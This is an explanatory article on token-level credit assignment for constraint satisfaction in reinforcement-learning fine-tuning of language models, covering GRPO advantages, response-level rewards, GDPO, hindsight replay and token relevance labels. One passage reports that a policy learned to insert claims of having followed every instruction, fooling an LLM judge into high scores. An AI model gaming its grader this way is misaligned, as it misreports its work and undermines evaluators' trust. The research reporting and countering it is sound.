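# Token-level credit assignment for constraint satisfaction in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

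## How reinforcement learning uses instruction constraints

Token-level credit assignment for constraint satisfaction is a group of methods, most of them from 2026, for training language models to follow detailed instructions. People often attach explicit requirements to a request, such as a length limit, a phrase to end on, a tone, or a ban on certain words. Each checkable requirement is a *constraint*, and the constraints attached to one instruction form its *rubric*. Developers commonly train models on rubrics by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a checking procedure scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The usual procedure gives each response a single score and applies it equally to every part of the text. Token-level methods instead estimate which parts satisfied or broke each constraint, and apply the reward or penalty to those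 parts.

A language model builds text from *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. Because the draw is random, one prompt can yield many different responses. Researchers call generating them *sampling*. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is the *policy*, and the number assigned to a finished response is its *reward*. Training uses the reward to compute an *advantage* for each token. The sign of the advantage determines whether training raises (if positive) or lowers (if negative) the probability of that token in that context, and its size determines how strongly.

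Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the later training of language models into fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last improves performance in domains where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. Constraint training extends this method to instructions, since a program can also check requirements such as word count.

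### Hard and soft constraints

A *verifier* decides whether a response satisfies a constraint. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), a token-level method, sorts constraints by the verifier they need, following *VerIF* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for instruction following. A *hard constraint* is one that a fixed rule can check, such as a word limit or a required format. A *soft constraint* concerns meaning or style, and a second language model judges whether the response satisfies it. In *Rubrics to Tokens*, this judge receives the prompt, the response and one criterion at a time, and answers yes or no. It is instructed to answer "no" for even a minor inaccuracy and to ignore the other requirements.

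Judges make more mistakes than correctly written rules do. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' verdicts with those of human experts using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both false alarms and misses. An off-the-shelf Llama 4 Maverick model scored 0.515. Fine-tuning on expert verdicts raised its score to 0.728, about level with OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.723. Early in the experiments, the policy also learned to write sentences claiming that it had followed every instruction, which misled the judge into giving high scores. The researchers responded by adding two criteria to every rubric, one against such self-praise and one against responses that break off mid-sentence. Verdicts on soft constraints are therefore estimates, and their errors carry over into token-level methods that use them.

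### Two ways to score a whole response

Suppose a rubric has $n$ constraints, and let $v_k$ be 1 if the response satisfies constraint $k$ and 0 if it does not. Training needs one number, and there are two common ways to get it. The *all-or-nothing reward* multiplies the verdicts, so that a single failure brings the result to 0:

$$R_{\text{all}} = v_1 \times v_2 \times \dots \times v_n$$

The *constraint satisfaction rate* averages them:

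$$R_{\text{rate}} = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_n}{n}$$

Both are *response-level rewards*, which give one score to a whole response. *VerIF* averages, while He and colleagues train with all-or-nothing reward by default. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) adds up the constraint rewards, with an optional weight on each. With equal weights, adding and averaging have the same effect under the training algorithm described next, because all the responses it compares share one rubric and the factor $n$ cancels.

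### Group Relative Policy Optimization

A raw reward is hard to use by itself. A satisfaction rate of two thirds may be excellent on a difficult prompt and poor on an easy one, so training needs a baseline. Older methods trained a second model, often about as large as the policy, to predict the reward to expect at each token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without it. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. If $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, its advantage is

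$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

or in words, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the basic version of the method every token of response $i$ receives this same $A_i$. That is *uniform credit*.

The policy then changes so as to increase an objective $J$. Let $o_{i,t}$ be token $t$ of response $i$, $T_i$ the number of tokens in that response, and $q$ the prompt. Each token contributes a term $\ell_{i,t}$. The objective averages these terms within each response, then across the group, and finally ($\mathbb{E}$) over prompts and samples:

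$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\ell_{i,1} + \ell_{i,2} + \dots + \ell_{i,T_i}}{T_i}\right]$$

$$w_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\ o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\ o_{i,<t})}$$

The ratio $w_{i,t}$ compares the token's probability under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that wrote the response. It starts at 1, and the objective favours raising it when the advantage is positive and lowering it when the advantage is negative. The clip limits how far a single batch of responses can move the policy. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops increasing once the ratio passes 1.2 for a token with positive advantage, or falls below 0.8 for a token with negative advantage. Taking the minimum preserves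 the gradient when the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, so the update can still correct it. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises the policy for moving away from a reference copy of itself. Implementations vary. *Rubrics to Tokens*, for example, omits this penalty and averages over all the tokens in the group instead of averaging within each response first.

### Four responses, three constraints

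Take a bank that wants a short explanation of compound interest. The rubric has three constraints: use no digits, keep a friendly tone, and end with the phrase "Call us any time." Two are hard and the tone is soft. The policy writes four responses, and the verifier returns these verdicts:

| Response | No digits | Friendly tone | Closing phrase | Satisfaction rate | Its advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Its advantage |
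|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.73 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.58 |

The satisfaction rates have a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.236, so C, which lies 0.33 above the mean, gets 0.33 / 0.236 = +1.41. The all-or-nothing rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Both are population standard deviations, which divide by four. Dividing by three instead would give ±1.22 for the satisfaction rate, and +1.50 and −0.50 for all-or-nothing reward, with the same signs and order. *OR Else* (2026) points out that GRPO's estimate depends on this convention, as well as on group size and the diversity of rewards.

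A avoids digits but omits the closing phrase, while B includes the phrase but uses digits. Both receive the same advantage under either reward. Under the satisfaction rate that advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from either mistake. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) call this *reward ambiguity* in *Replay Failures as Successes*. They add that a higher-scoring response can still violate a constraint that a lower-scoring one satisfies, so preferring it can teach the policy to neglect that constraint. For instance, A has a higher satisfaction rate than D, but D ends with the required phrase and A does not. More information is lost as the number of constraints grows. Seven constraints allow 128 patterns of verdicts, but the satisfaction rate has only eight possible values and the all-or-nothing reward has two.

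All-or-nothing reward also suffers from *reward sparsity*. If C is replaced with a curt but otherwise correct response, with verdicts (1, 0, 1), every response fails at least one constraint. Every reward is then 0, and so is every advantage (implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero), so the group provides no training signal. The satisfaction rate still provides one, giving A, B and the curt response an advantage of +0.58 each and D an advantage of −1.73. Training therefore reinforces three responses that each break a different constraint, including the tokens that break it.

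How often a group is wasted depends on the policy's starting ability. If a policy satisfies each of seven constraints 80% of the time, independently, it satisfies all seven in 21% of its responses, and about 15% of groups of eight contain no success. At 50% per constraint, about 94% of groups contain no success. Real failures tend to cluster in the same responses, so such groups are less common in practice than under independence, but weak models still produce them on long rubrics.

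Averaging does not remove the difficulty altogether. Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, train on satisfaction rates and describe three faults in the way GRPO normalises them:

- When all rewards in a group are equal, the signal vanishes, exactly as with all-or-nothing reward. Four responses that each satisfy two constraints out of three are enough for this, even if they fail different ones.
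- When rewards are nearly equal, dividing by a small standard deviation inflates the difference. If three responses satisfy seven constraints of eight and a fourth satisfies all eight, the advantages are −0.58 three times and +1.73, the same as in the all-or-nothing column above.
- Subtracting the mean discards the absolute level. In a weaker group with rates of 0.33, 0.33, 0.67 and 0, the response that satisfies two constraints gets +1.41, where A and B got nothing for the same achievement.

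Some methods normalise each constraint's reward separately before combining them, which preserves more of the pattern of verdicts.

### Training data and benchmarks

Several experiments on token-level credit use the same training set, HIR-16K, which Zhang and colleagues built for their method. It holds 16,969 queries, each with at least five constraints, drawn from four public sources and supplemented with synthetic constraints. The set contains 76,456 hard constraints and 46,536 soft ones, or about seven per query.

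Four benchmarks recur in the results:

- **IFEval** has 541 prompts built from 25 constraint templates, all checkable by short Python functions, such as word counts and required keywords. Pyatkin and colleagues considered it close to saturated by mid-2025, with many models above 80%.
- **IFBench**, which Pyatkin and colleagues created to test whether that skill carries over to unfamiliar requirements, has 58 new code-checked constraints and 300 prompts (Zhang and colleagues count 294). One constraint demands two declarative sentences for every question.
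- **MulDimIF**, from Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MulDimIF*, has 1,200 code-checked test prompts on content, format, language and length, in four levels of difficulty. Across 18 models, average accuracy fell from 80.8% at the easiest level, with one or two constraints, to 36.8% at the hardest, with four to eight.
- **AdvancedIF**, from He and colleagues at Meta, has 1,645 prompts with rubrics, all by human experts. They cover complex single requests, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, and instructions in a system prompt (the standing directions that a developer gives a model). The judge is o3-mini, so the verdicts carry the error rate described above.

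Researchers report two accuracies on such benchmarks, which correspond to the two rewards. *Per-prompt accuracy* is the share of prompts on which the response satisfies every constraint. *Per-constraint accuracy* is the share of individual constraints satisfied. If the four bank responses were answers to four separate prompts, accuracy would be 25% per prompt and 67% per constraint. The gap is also large in practice. In *Rubrics to Tokens*, the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct starts at 44.3% per prompt and 79.2% per constraint on AdvancedIF. Papers name these measures inconsistently. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses "instruction level" for the per-constraint figure on IFEval, while Zhang and colleagues use "instruction-level accuracy" for the per-prompt one.

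The benchmarks also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. HIR-16K includes material from MulDimIF, whose training and test prompts come from the same generator. When *Rubrics to Tokens* trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HIR-16K with plain satisfaction-rate reward, per-prompt accuracy rose from 56.1% to 74.4% on MulDimIF, but only from 31.0% to 32.3% on IFBench. A large gain on MulDimIF is therefore weaker evidence of a general ability to follow instructions than a smaller gain on IFBench.

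Experiments disagree on which of the two rewards works better. He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick with each and reached 58.1% on AdvancedIF with all-or-nothing reward, against 53.6% with the satisfaction rate. They suggest that the stricter reward matches how the benchmark counts success, and that the satisfaction rate may be more affected by noise in the judge's verdicts. Zhang and colleagues tested three smaller models on seven benchmarks, and the satisfaction rate gave higher per-prompt accuracy in 17 of 21 comparisons, usually by about a point. *Rubrics to Tokens* used the same training set and starting models as Zhang and colleagues, but all-or-nothing reward did better in nine of its twelve comparisons. Which reward does better evidently depends on details of the training set-up, so a fair test of token-level credit has to check whether it beats both.

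### Which tokens earned the score?

Whichever reward training uses, it is a single number given after the last token. Response D in the example ends with the right phrase, but under uniform credit the tokens of that phrase receive the same −1.41 as the digits and the brusque wording. Determining which tokens earned the score is the *credit assignment* problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the subject, describes a response as a sequence of actions, one per token, with a reward only at the end. It calls GRPO's equal treatment of tokens a crude approximation that nevertheless works for shorter responses.

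A checker for a mathematical answer often reports only "right" or "wrong", while a verifier with a rubric returns a separate verdict on each constraint. Combining those verdicts into one response-level reward discards most of this information before training begins. Even if the verdicts are kept separate, a 0 for "use no digits" identifies the broken constraint but not where the response broke it. *Rubrics to Tokens* starts from the hypothesis that, for many constraints, only a few tokens determine whether the response complies. For example, if the rubric forbids mathematical formulas, the penalty should apply only to the tokens of the formula.

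## What one score per response teaches individual tokens

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, and this improves constraint satisfaction even if only a few tokens decide whether the response complies. It works because uniform credit is right on average. Any single response credits many tokens wrongly, but over many responses those errors tend to cancel, while the tokens that affect the reward are consistently pushed in the same direction. Finer credit can therefore help mainly by reaching the same result with fewer responses.

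### The policy-gradient identity

Training tries to raise the expected reward. For one prompt $q$, this is the reward $R(y)$ of every possible response $y$, weighted by the probability $\pi(y\mid q)$ that the policy writes it:

$$J = \sum_y \pi(y\mid q)\,R(y)$$

The gradient $\nabla J$ is the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises $J$ fastest. The reward of a given text does not depend on the parameters, so only $\pi$ changes, and calculus gives $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. Hence

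$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi(y\mid q)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid q) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid q)\big]$$

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Let $g_t = \nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid q,\,y_{<t})$ be the parameter change that most increases the log-probability of token $t$ in its context. Then, for a response of $T$ tokens,

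$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_T)\big]$$

This is the policy-gradient identity. The same reward multiplies every token's $g_t$, although nothing in the derivation assumes that the tokens contributed equally.

Tokens that do not affect the reward drop out of the average. At any position the probabilities of all possible tokens sum to 1, so the policy cannot make all of them likelier at once, and the average of $g_t$ over the policy's own choices is zero:

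$$\sum_v \pi(v)\,\nabla\log\pi(v) = \sum_v \nabla\pi(v) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

If the expected reward, given the text so far, is the same number $c$ whichever token comes next, that position's average contribution to the gradient is $c \times 0 = 0$. Where the choice does matter, the chosen token is weighted, on average, by the expected reward after it minus the expected reward just before it, which is the credit one would want to give it.

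Because of the same zero average, subtracting a fixed baseline does not change the average gradient. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that if every token receives the response's reward minus a fixed baseline, the token-level objective has the true gradient at the policy that generated the responses. GRPO's baseline is not quite fixed, because the group mean includes the response's own reward, but this only multiplies the average gradient by $1 - 1/G$. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the response's length, and clipping all alter the average gradient, so the paper's result is exact only without them.

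It also requires the policy being trained to match the one that generated the responses. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, show that when the two differ, the token-level objective is only a first-order approximation to the true one. The approximation worsens as updates accumulate on old responses, though clipping helps limit this. It also worsens when the generation software computes slightly different probabilities from the training software.

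### The cost in variance

An update that is right on average does not help much if averaging out the noise takes thousands of responses. Suppose one token in a response decides the reward and 100 others have no effect. At each position the policy chooses between two equally likely words, and each position has its own parameter. $g_t$ is +0.5 for one word and −0.5 for the other. The advantage is +1 if the deciding word is right and −1 if it is wrong. At the deciding position, the right word contributes (+1)(+0.5) and the wrong one (−1)(−0.5), so every response moves that parameter by +0.5, towards the right word. Each of the other 100 parameters moves by +0.5 or −0.5 at random.

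Together the random movements have a length of $0.5 \times \sqrt{100} = 5$, ten times the signal. Averaging over $n$ responses divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so reducing it to the size of the signal takes 100 responses, or 400 if there are 400 idle tokens. Crediting only the deciding token would remove the noise without averaging. These figures are only illustrative because real models share parameters between positions, but the main argument for finer credit is that the number of responses needed grows with the number of idle tokens.

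*Factored Policy Gradients* (Spooner, Vadori and Ganesh, 2021) proves a general version for problems with several objectives, in which each part of an action influences only some of them. It represents the links between parts and objectives as a network. If the network is correct, each part's update can leave out the objectives that part does not influence. This keeps the gradient correct on average and removes terms that only added variance. Under a rubric, a token that affects only the closing phrase can therefore be updated using only the verdict on that phrase.

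If the network omits a real link, the gradient is no longer correct on average, so a poor guess about which tokens matter can do harm that uniform credit does not. The proof also covers only policies that choose the parts of an action independently, whereas a language model writes tokens in order and each one influences those that follow. For example, the words "if you deposit" contain no digit but make one more likely soon after, so the tokens that cause a violation are not always the ones where it appears.

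### Cancellation between good and bad responses

GRPO already reduces some of this noise because it compares several responses to the same prompt. In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined how this happens by recording every token's probability immediately before and after a single training step. ("Critic-free" refers to methods such as GRPO that do not train a second model to predict rewards.) They trained three Qwen models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

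Nearly half of the tokens changed probability in the opposite direction to their response's advantage, becoming less likely in correct responses or more likely in incorrect ones. The proportions of tokens that became more and less likely were almost the same in both kinds of response. This pattern largely disappeared when Cheng and colleagues trained on the correct responses alone, so it must come from interaction between correct and incorrect responses.

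A first-order approximation shows how. Let $N$ be the number of tokens in the batch, $\eta$ the step size, and $A_j$ the advantage that token $j$ inherits from its response. The change in the token's log-probability is approximately

$$\Delta\log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j\lVert g_j\rVert^2 + \sum_{k\neq j} A_k\,\langle g_j, g_k\rangle\Big)$$

The first term depends on the token's own advantage. The second adds the influence of every other token in the batch. The inner product $\langle g_j, g_k\rangle$ is positive when making token $k$ more likely also makes token $j$ more likely, and it is close to zero for most pairs. To find the exceptions, Cheng and colleagues approximated the gradient with the last layer's gradient. If $j$ and $k$ are the same word, with probabilities $p_j$ and $p_k$ in their contexts, the inner product is proportional to $(1-p_j)(1-p_k)$. That factor is 0.49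 when both probabilities are 0.3, and 0.0001 when both are 0.99. Strong coupling is therefore mainly between occurrences of the same word that the policy was unsure about.

They tested this by removing selected tokens from an update and checking whether a candidate token became less likely than with them included. Randomly selected tokens had raised the candidate's probability in about 50% of cases, as expected by chance. Tokens that matched the candidate and had low confidence had raised it in about 75% of cases, and tokens with only one of those properties had a weaker effect. The test used plain gradient descent because the first step of Adam, a common optimiser, keeps little more than the sign of each parameter's gradient, which would have hidden the differences between tokens. The test shows that the coupling exists but does not measure its exact strength in ordinary training.

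The *cancellation hypothesis* follows from the fact that the advantages in a group sum to zero. If all four responses in the bank example open with "Compound interest is", the contexts are identical, and under the satisfaction rate the contributions to those words are 0, 0, +1.41 and −1.41, which sum to zero. (If GRPO averages within each response first, differences in length make the cancellation approximate.) Wording that appears more often in the better responses receives a positive net contribution. In effect, the update to a piece of wording measures how its presence varies with the advantage across the group.

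Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the updates that remain after cancellation favor useful tokens. To estimate a token's value, they had the policy finish a solution 256 times with the token in place and 256 times from the point just before it, then compared the success rates. They divided the difference by one minus the token's probability, because some completions in the second set began with the same token anyway. Tokens that training had made more likely had higher values on average than those it had made less likely, in both correct and incorrect responses. The gap was small enough that they plotted it in thousandths, but it widened as they raised the number of responses per problem from one to eight.

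*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) gives a related account for responses that begin identically and diverge later. It shows that GRPO implicitly scores the shared beginning by the mean reward of all the responses that continue from it, and finds that such overlaps are very frequent in practice. Both accounts require rewards to differ within the group.

If cancellation matters, training should improve when updates preserve it. Common software splits a batch into smaller updates at random, which can separate a good response from the bad one that would offset it. Cheng and colleagues kept all the responses to a problem in the same update, and delayed updates until successes and failures were both well represented. With these two changes, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.8% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 31.9% to 36.1% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and from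 49.1% to 50.8% for Qwen3-4B-Base. The model with the largest gain had collapsed under ordinary training, so part of that gain reflects stability rather than better credit assignment.

All of these experiments use math problems with a single right-or-wrong reward, so the hypothesis may not carry over directly to constraints. With a rubric, the advantage combines verdicts on several constraints, and wording that satisfies one constraint can appear mostly in responses that fail the others.

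### Normalising each constraint separately

One response-level remedy keeps the verdicts apart for longer. GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), which Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, developed at NVIDIA, normalises each constraint's reward within the group and only then adds the results. If $v_{i,k}$ is the verdict on constraint $k$ for response $i$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that verdict over the group, then

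$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{v_{i,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

A final step rescales these sums over the whole batch, so that advantages do not grow with the number of constraints.

In the bank example, half of the responses avoid digits, so a pass on that constraint is worth +1 and a failure −1. Three of the four have a friendly tone, so a pass is worth +0.58 and a failure −1.73, and the same holds for the closing phrase. Before the final rescaling, the totals are:

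- **A:** 1 + 0.58 − 1.73 = −0.15
- **B:** −1 + 0.58 + 0.58 = +0.15
- **C:** 1 + 0.58 + 0.58 = +2.15
- **D:** −1 − 1.73 + 0.58 = −2.15

(The sums use unrounded values.) A and B tied under both response-level rewards, but A now ranks below B because it failed a constraint that every other response satisfied.

Adding the advantages of the responses that contain a given kind of wording gives a rough idea of the net push on it. This assumes that the wording is similar enough across responses to couple fully:

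| Wording | Found in | All-or-nothing reward | Satisfaction rate | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | B, D | −1.15 | −1.41 | −2.00 |
| Friendly phrasing | A, B, C | +0.58 | +1.41 | +2.15 |
| Closing phrase | B, C, D | +0.58 | 0 | +0.15 |

Under the satisfaction rate, the closing phrase gets no net push, even though the user asked for it. C and D both contain it, but their advantages cancel out, and B's advantage is zero. GDPO gives the phrase a small positive push. Four responses are too few to separate the phrase from the faults that happen to accompany it, though larger groups would usually do better.

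GDPO does not resolve every tie. In one example, Liu and colleagues expect non-zero advantages for three responses that each earn one of two rewards, with verdicts (1, 1, 0) on the first and (0, 0, 1) on the second. But the normalised rewards are exact opposites, so they sum to zero for each response. More importantly, every token in a response still shares one value, so the tokens in D's correct ending receive −2.15 like the rest.

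GDPO mostly did better than GRPO in Liu and colleagues' experiments. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, average accuracy over five runs was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7% and 76.3%. A simpler fix, leaving out the division by the standard deviation, also separates some ties, but it reduced correct formatting to 0%. On coding tasks with three rewards, pass rates were about equal, but models trained with GDPO wrote fewer programs that crashed or failed to compile.

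The benefit is much smaller on instructions with many constraints. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, trained models on prompts with five to thirteen code-checked constraints. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the benchmark average was 61.37 for GDPO and 61.12 for GRPO. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was 56.67 for GDPO and 56.54 for GRPO. Both differences are smaller than the variation between random seeds, which was 0.3 to 0.8 points. The benefit may be smaller here because constraint verdicts are all 0 or 1, whereas the tool-calling rewards have different scales (−3 to 3 for correctness, 0 or 1 for format) that separate normalisation evens out.

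### Other response-level remedies

A verdict of 0 also doesn't show how badly a response failed. *ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit according to the size of the violation. The partial reward is $e^{-3d}$, where $d$ is the deviation from the permitted range divided by a typical size for that range. If the typical size for a 100-word limit is 100, a response of 110 words earns 0.74 and one of 150 words earns 0.22. The total reward is the number of satisfied constraints plus the average partial reward of the violated ones, all divided by the number of constraints, $n$. That average is always below 1, so near misses on several constraints add less to the reward than satisfying one more constraint would.

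With the same data and verifier, Qwen3-4B averaged 47.3% over four instruction-following benchmarks when trained with all-or-nothing reward, 50.0% with satisfaction rate and 52.8% with graded reward. The averages for Qwen3-8B were 49.4%, 53.3% and 55.2%. The rule that puts full satisfaction first is important, because when Wen and colleagues simply averaged the partial rewards, Qwen3-8B scored 53.5%, barely above its score with satisfaction rate. The method covers only objective constraints, so it would not help with the friendly tone.

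Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues designed MDP-GRPO to address the three faults they found in GRPO's normalisation. It samples each group at several temperatures (settings that control how randomly tokens are chosen) so that the responses differ more. It also mixes in a second advantage, measured against a fixed standard of half the constraints satisfied, and gives violations more weight than successes while capping both. With the default settings, A and B in the bank example would still receive the same advantage, but it would be about +0.11 instead of 0.

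With groups of eight responses, MDP-GRPO raised per-prompt accuracy on IFEval from GRPO's 62.4% to 64.1% for Gemma-2-2B and from 58.5% to 59.8% for Llama-3.2-3B. Some components scored higher alone than the full combination did. The capped, asymmetric weighting reached 65.8% on Gemma, and the fixed standard reached 62.5% on Llama. On FollowBench, which scores responses with both rules and judges, Llama's score rose only from 58.9% to 59.1%.

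Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR), the method for which Zhang and colleagues built HIR-16K, deletes the constraints that a response failed and treats the response as a success under the shortened instruction. Response A becomes a correct answer to a request for a friendly explanation without digits. Its failure under the original instruction also stays in the training batch, so the same text appears with two instructions that differ only in the request for a closing phrase. The policy writes six responses for each prompt, and HiR replays two of the failures, selecting them for variety early in training and increasingly for the number of constraints they satisfy.

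HiR needs only an all-or-nothing reward, yet it beat training with the satisfaction rate as the reward in all 21 comparisons. Per-prompt accuracy on IFBench rose from 26.6% to 30.4% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 36.9% to 40.5% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Replaying randomly chosen failures gave about half of that improvement, so the choice of failures matters as well as the relabelling. HiR still gives every token in a replayed response the same advantage.

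### When finer credit should help

These results suggest that the number of constraints is one factor in how much token-level credit can help. If seven constraints pass independently and at the same rate, each accounts for one seventh of the variance in the satisfaction rate. For a token that affects only one constraint, the other six sevenths is noise. Keeping the verdicts separate helps only if training also applies them to different tokens, which GDPO does not do because it adds them together before assigning credit to the text.

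The accuracy of uniform credit also depends on how much of the response determines whether a constraint is met. If a 400-word answer must include a four-word phrase, almost all of its tokens have no bearing on that constraint. A friendly tone or a required language depends on much of the text, so uniform credit is already close to correct. A word limit is an awkward case, because no single word breaks it.

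Finally, token-level credit should help most when there are few responses per prompt. Averaging and cancellation both improve with more responses, so a developer who samples large groups may get much of the benefit from uniform credit, while one who samples four or eight responses per prompt cannot rely on it. Small groups also limit what token-level credit can do. If every response in a group breaks a constraint, the normalised reward for that constraint is zero for all of them, and a method that only redistributes that reward gives no token any credit.

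## Labelling the relevant tokens and training a model to predict the labels

A method that credits tokens separately has to identify which tokens bear on which constraint. One approach is to mark the relevant tokens in many example responses, then train a second model to predict these marks in new responses. *Rubrics to Tokens* (RTT), from April 2026, applies this approach to constraints. Each token in the example responses has a *relevance label* of 1 if it bears on the constraint and 0 if it does not. The second model is a classifier that outputs a *relevance score* between 0 and 1 for each token.

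### What "relevant" can mean

The word "relevant" can refer to different parts of the same response. In one example from *Rubrics to Tokens*, the constraint forbids the word "ride", and the response is a story about a girl who brings her bike to a park. Near the end, she "didn't just ride a bike". A labeller could mark the whole story as the *checked text*, because a verifier has to search all of it for the forbidden word. A labeller could also mark only "ride", the *visible violation*, or the *cause*, an earlier choice that made the violation likely, such as writing about a bike.

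Under the policy-gradient identity, a token's credit should be the expected reward after it minus the expected reward before it, so tokens that make a violation more likely should be penalised even if they don't break the constraint themselves. Suppose a story must not contain the word "ride", and the policy's probability of finishing without it is 95% before it introduces a bike, 60% afterwards, and 20% immediately before it writes "ride". Introducing the bike lowers this probability by 35 percentage points, the text in between by 40, and "ride" itself by the last 20. A label on "ride" alone assigns all of the blame to that word. Training on this label can still help, since the policy may learn to write "pedal" at that point, but it doesn't correct the earlier choices that led there.

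When a model reasons before it answers, the mistake that causes a violation can occur long before the violation appears. In *AnchorCredit*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) train a model to reason about a product from its picture and description, then state its weight, its dimensions and whether it folds. The verifier checks only the stated values, but the mistake that caused a wrong weight may be several sentences earlier.

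Most labelling projects label only the violations that a careful reader can find, because measuring what caused a violation takes experiments. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, needed 512 completions to estimate the value of one token.

### Labels from human readers

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, paid crowd workers to mark errors in about 3,350 answers that a small language model had written from supplied passages. The workers highlighted text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and text that was false or unsupported by the passages. Two workers independently labelled the same 300 answers, and they seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended.

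The workers agreed more often about larger units. When Wu and colleagues split sentences at commas and semicolons, the workers agreed about irrelevance, repetition and incoherence for 83% of the pieces. They agreed about factual errors for 92% of whole sentences. Wu and colleagues therefore assigned rewards to pieces and sentences instead of exact spans. This suggests that token labels for soft constraints are less precise than they look, since two careful readers would probably mark different tokens.

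Omissions were another difficulty, because missing information has no location in the text. The workers could record it only for the answer as a whole, and a single reward at the end of the answer accounted for it.

Wu and colleagues then trained one model for each type of error. The model for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence classified 69.6% of pieces correctly, in data split almost evenly between faulty and sound text. The model for factual errors classified 77.8% of sentences correctly. Both figures are below the agreement between workers. Even so, the policy trained on these rewards made fewer errors of each type than one trained on people's overall preferences between answers, so fairly rough labels can still help. But labelling each answer took a worker about six minutes and cost about $1.65, and Wu and colleagues asked whether a model such as GPT-4 could supply the feedback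 instead.

### Labels from minimal edits

Several groups tried training models to predict token labels in 2024. A common technique was to have a strong language model correct a poor response with as few changes as possible, and to treat the changed words as faulty.

*TLCR* (Token-Level Continuous Reward, 2024) starts from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. GPT-4 compares the two and makes minimal edits to the worse one. Tokens that it deletes or replaces get a negative label, tokens that it inserts get a positive label, and the rest are neutral. A classifier then learns to estimate the probability $D$ that a token is positive, with a target of 0.5 for neutral tokens. The token's reward is $2D - 1$, which ranges from −1 to +1 and is close to 0 when the classifier is uncertain. In one example, the classifier marked "Elon Musk" as negative in an answer that wrongly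 named Musk as the head of the food company Mars.

The classifier predicted 81.4% of held-out labels correctly. Those labels also came from GPT-4's edits, because human labels for single tokens are hard to obtain. The accuracy therefore measures how well the classifier imitates GPT-4, not whether GPT-4 changed the right words.

In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used Claude 2 as the editor and measured the effect of the edited data separately from that of the token-level rewards. A policy trained with both won 51.6% of comparisons with a fixed reference model. One trained on the same edited data but with a single reward per response won 51.2%, and ordinary training won 46.5%, each with an uncertainty of 1.8 points. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the edited examples, since the token-level rewards added only 0.4 points,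 which is less than the uncertainty.

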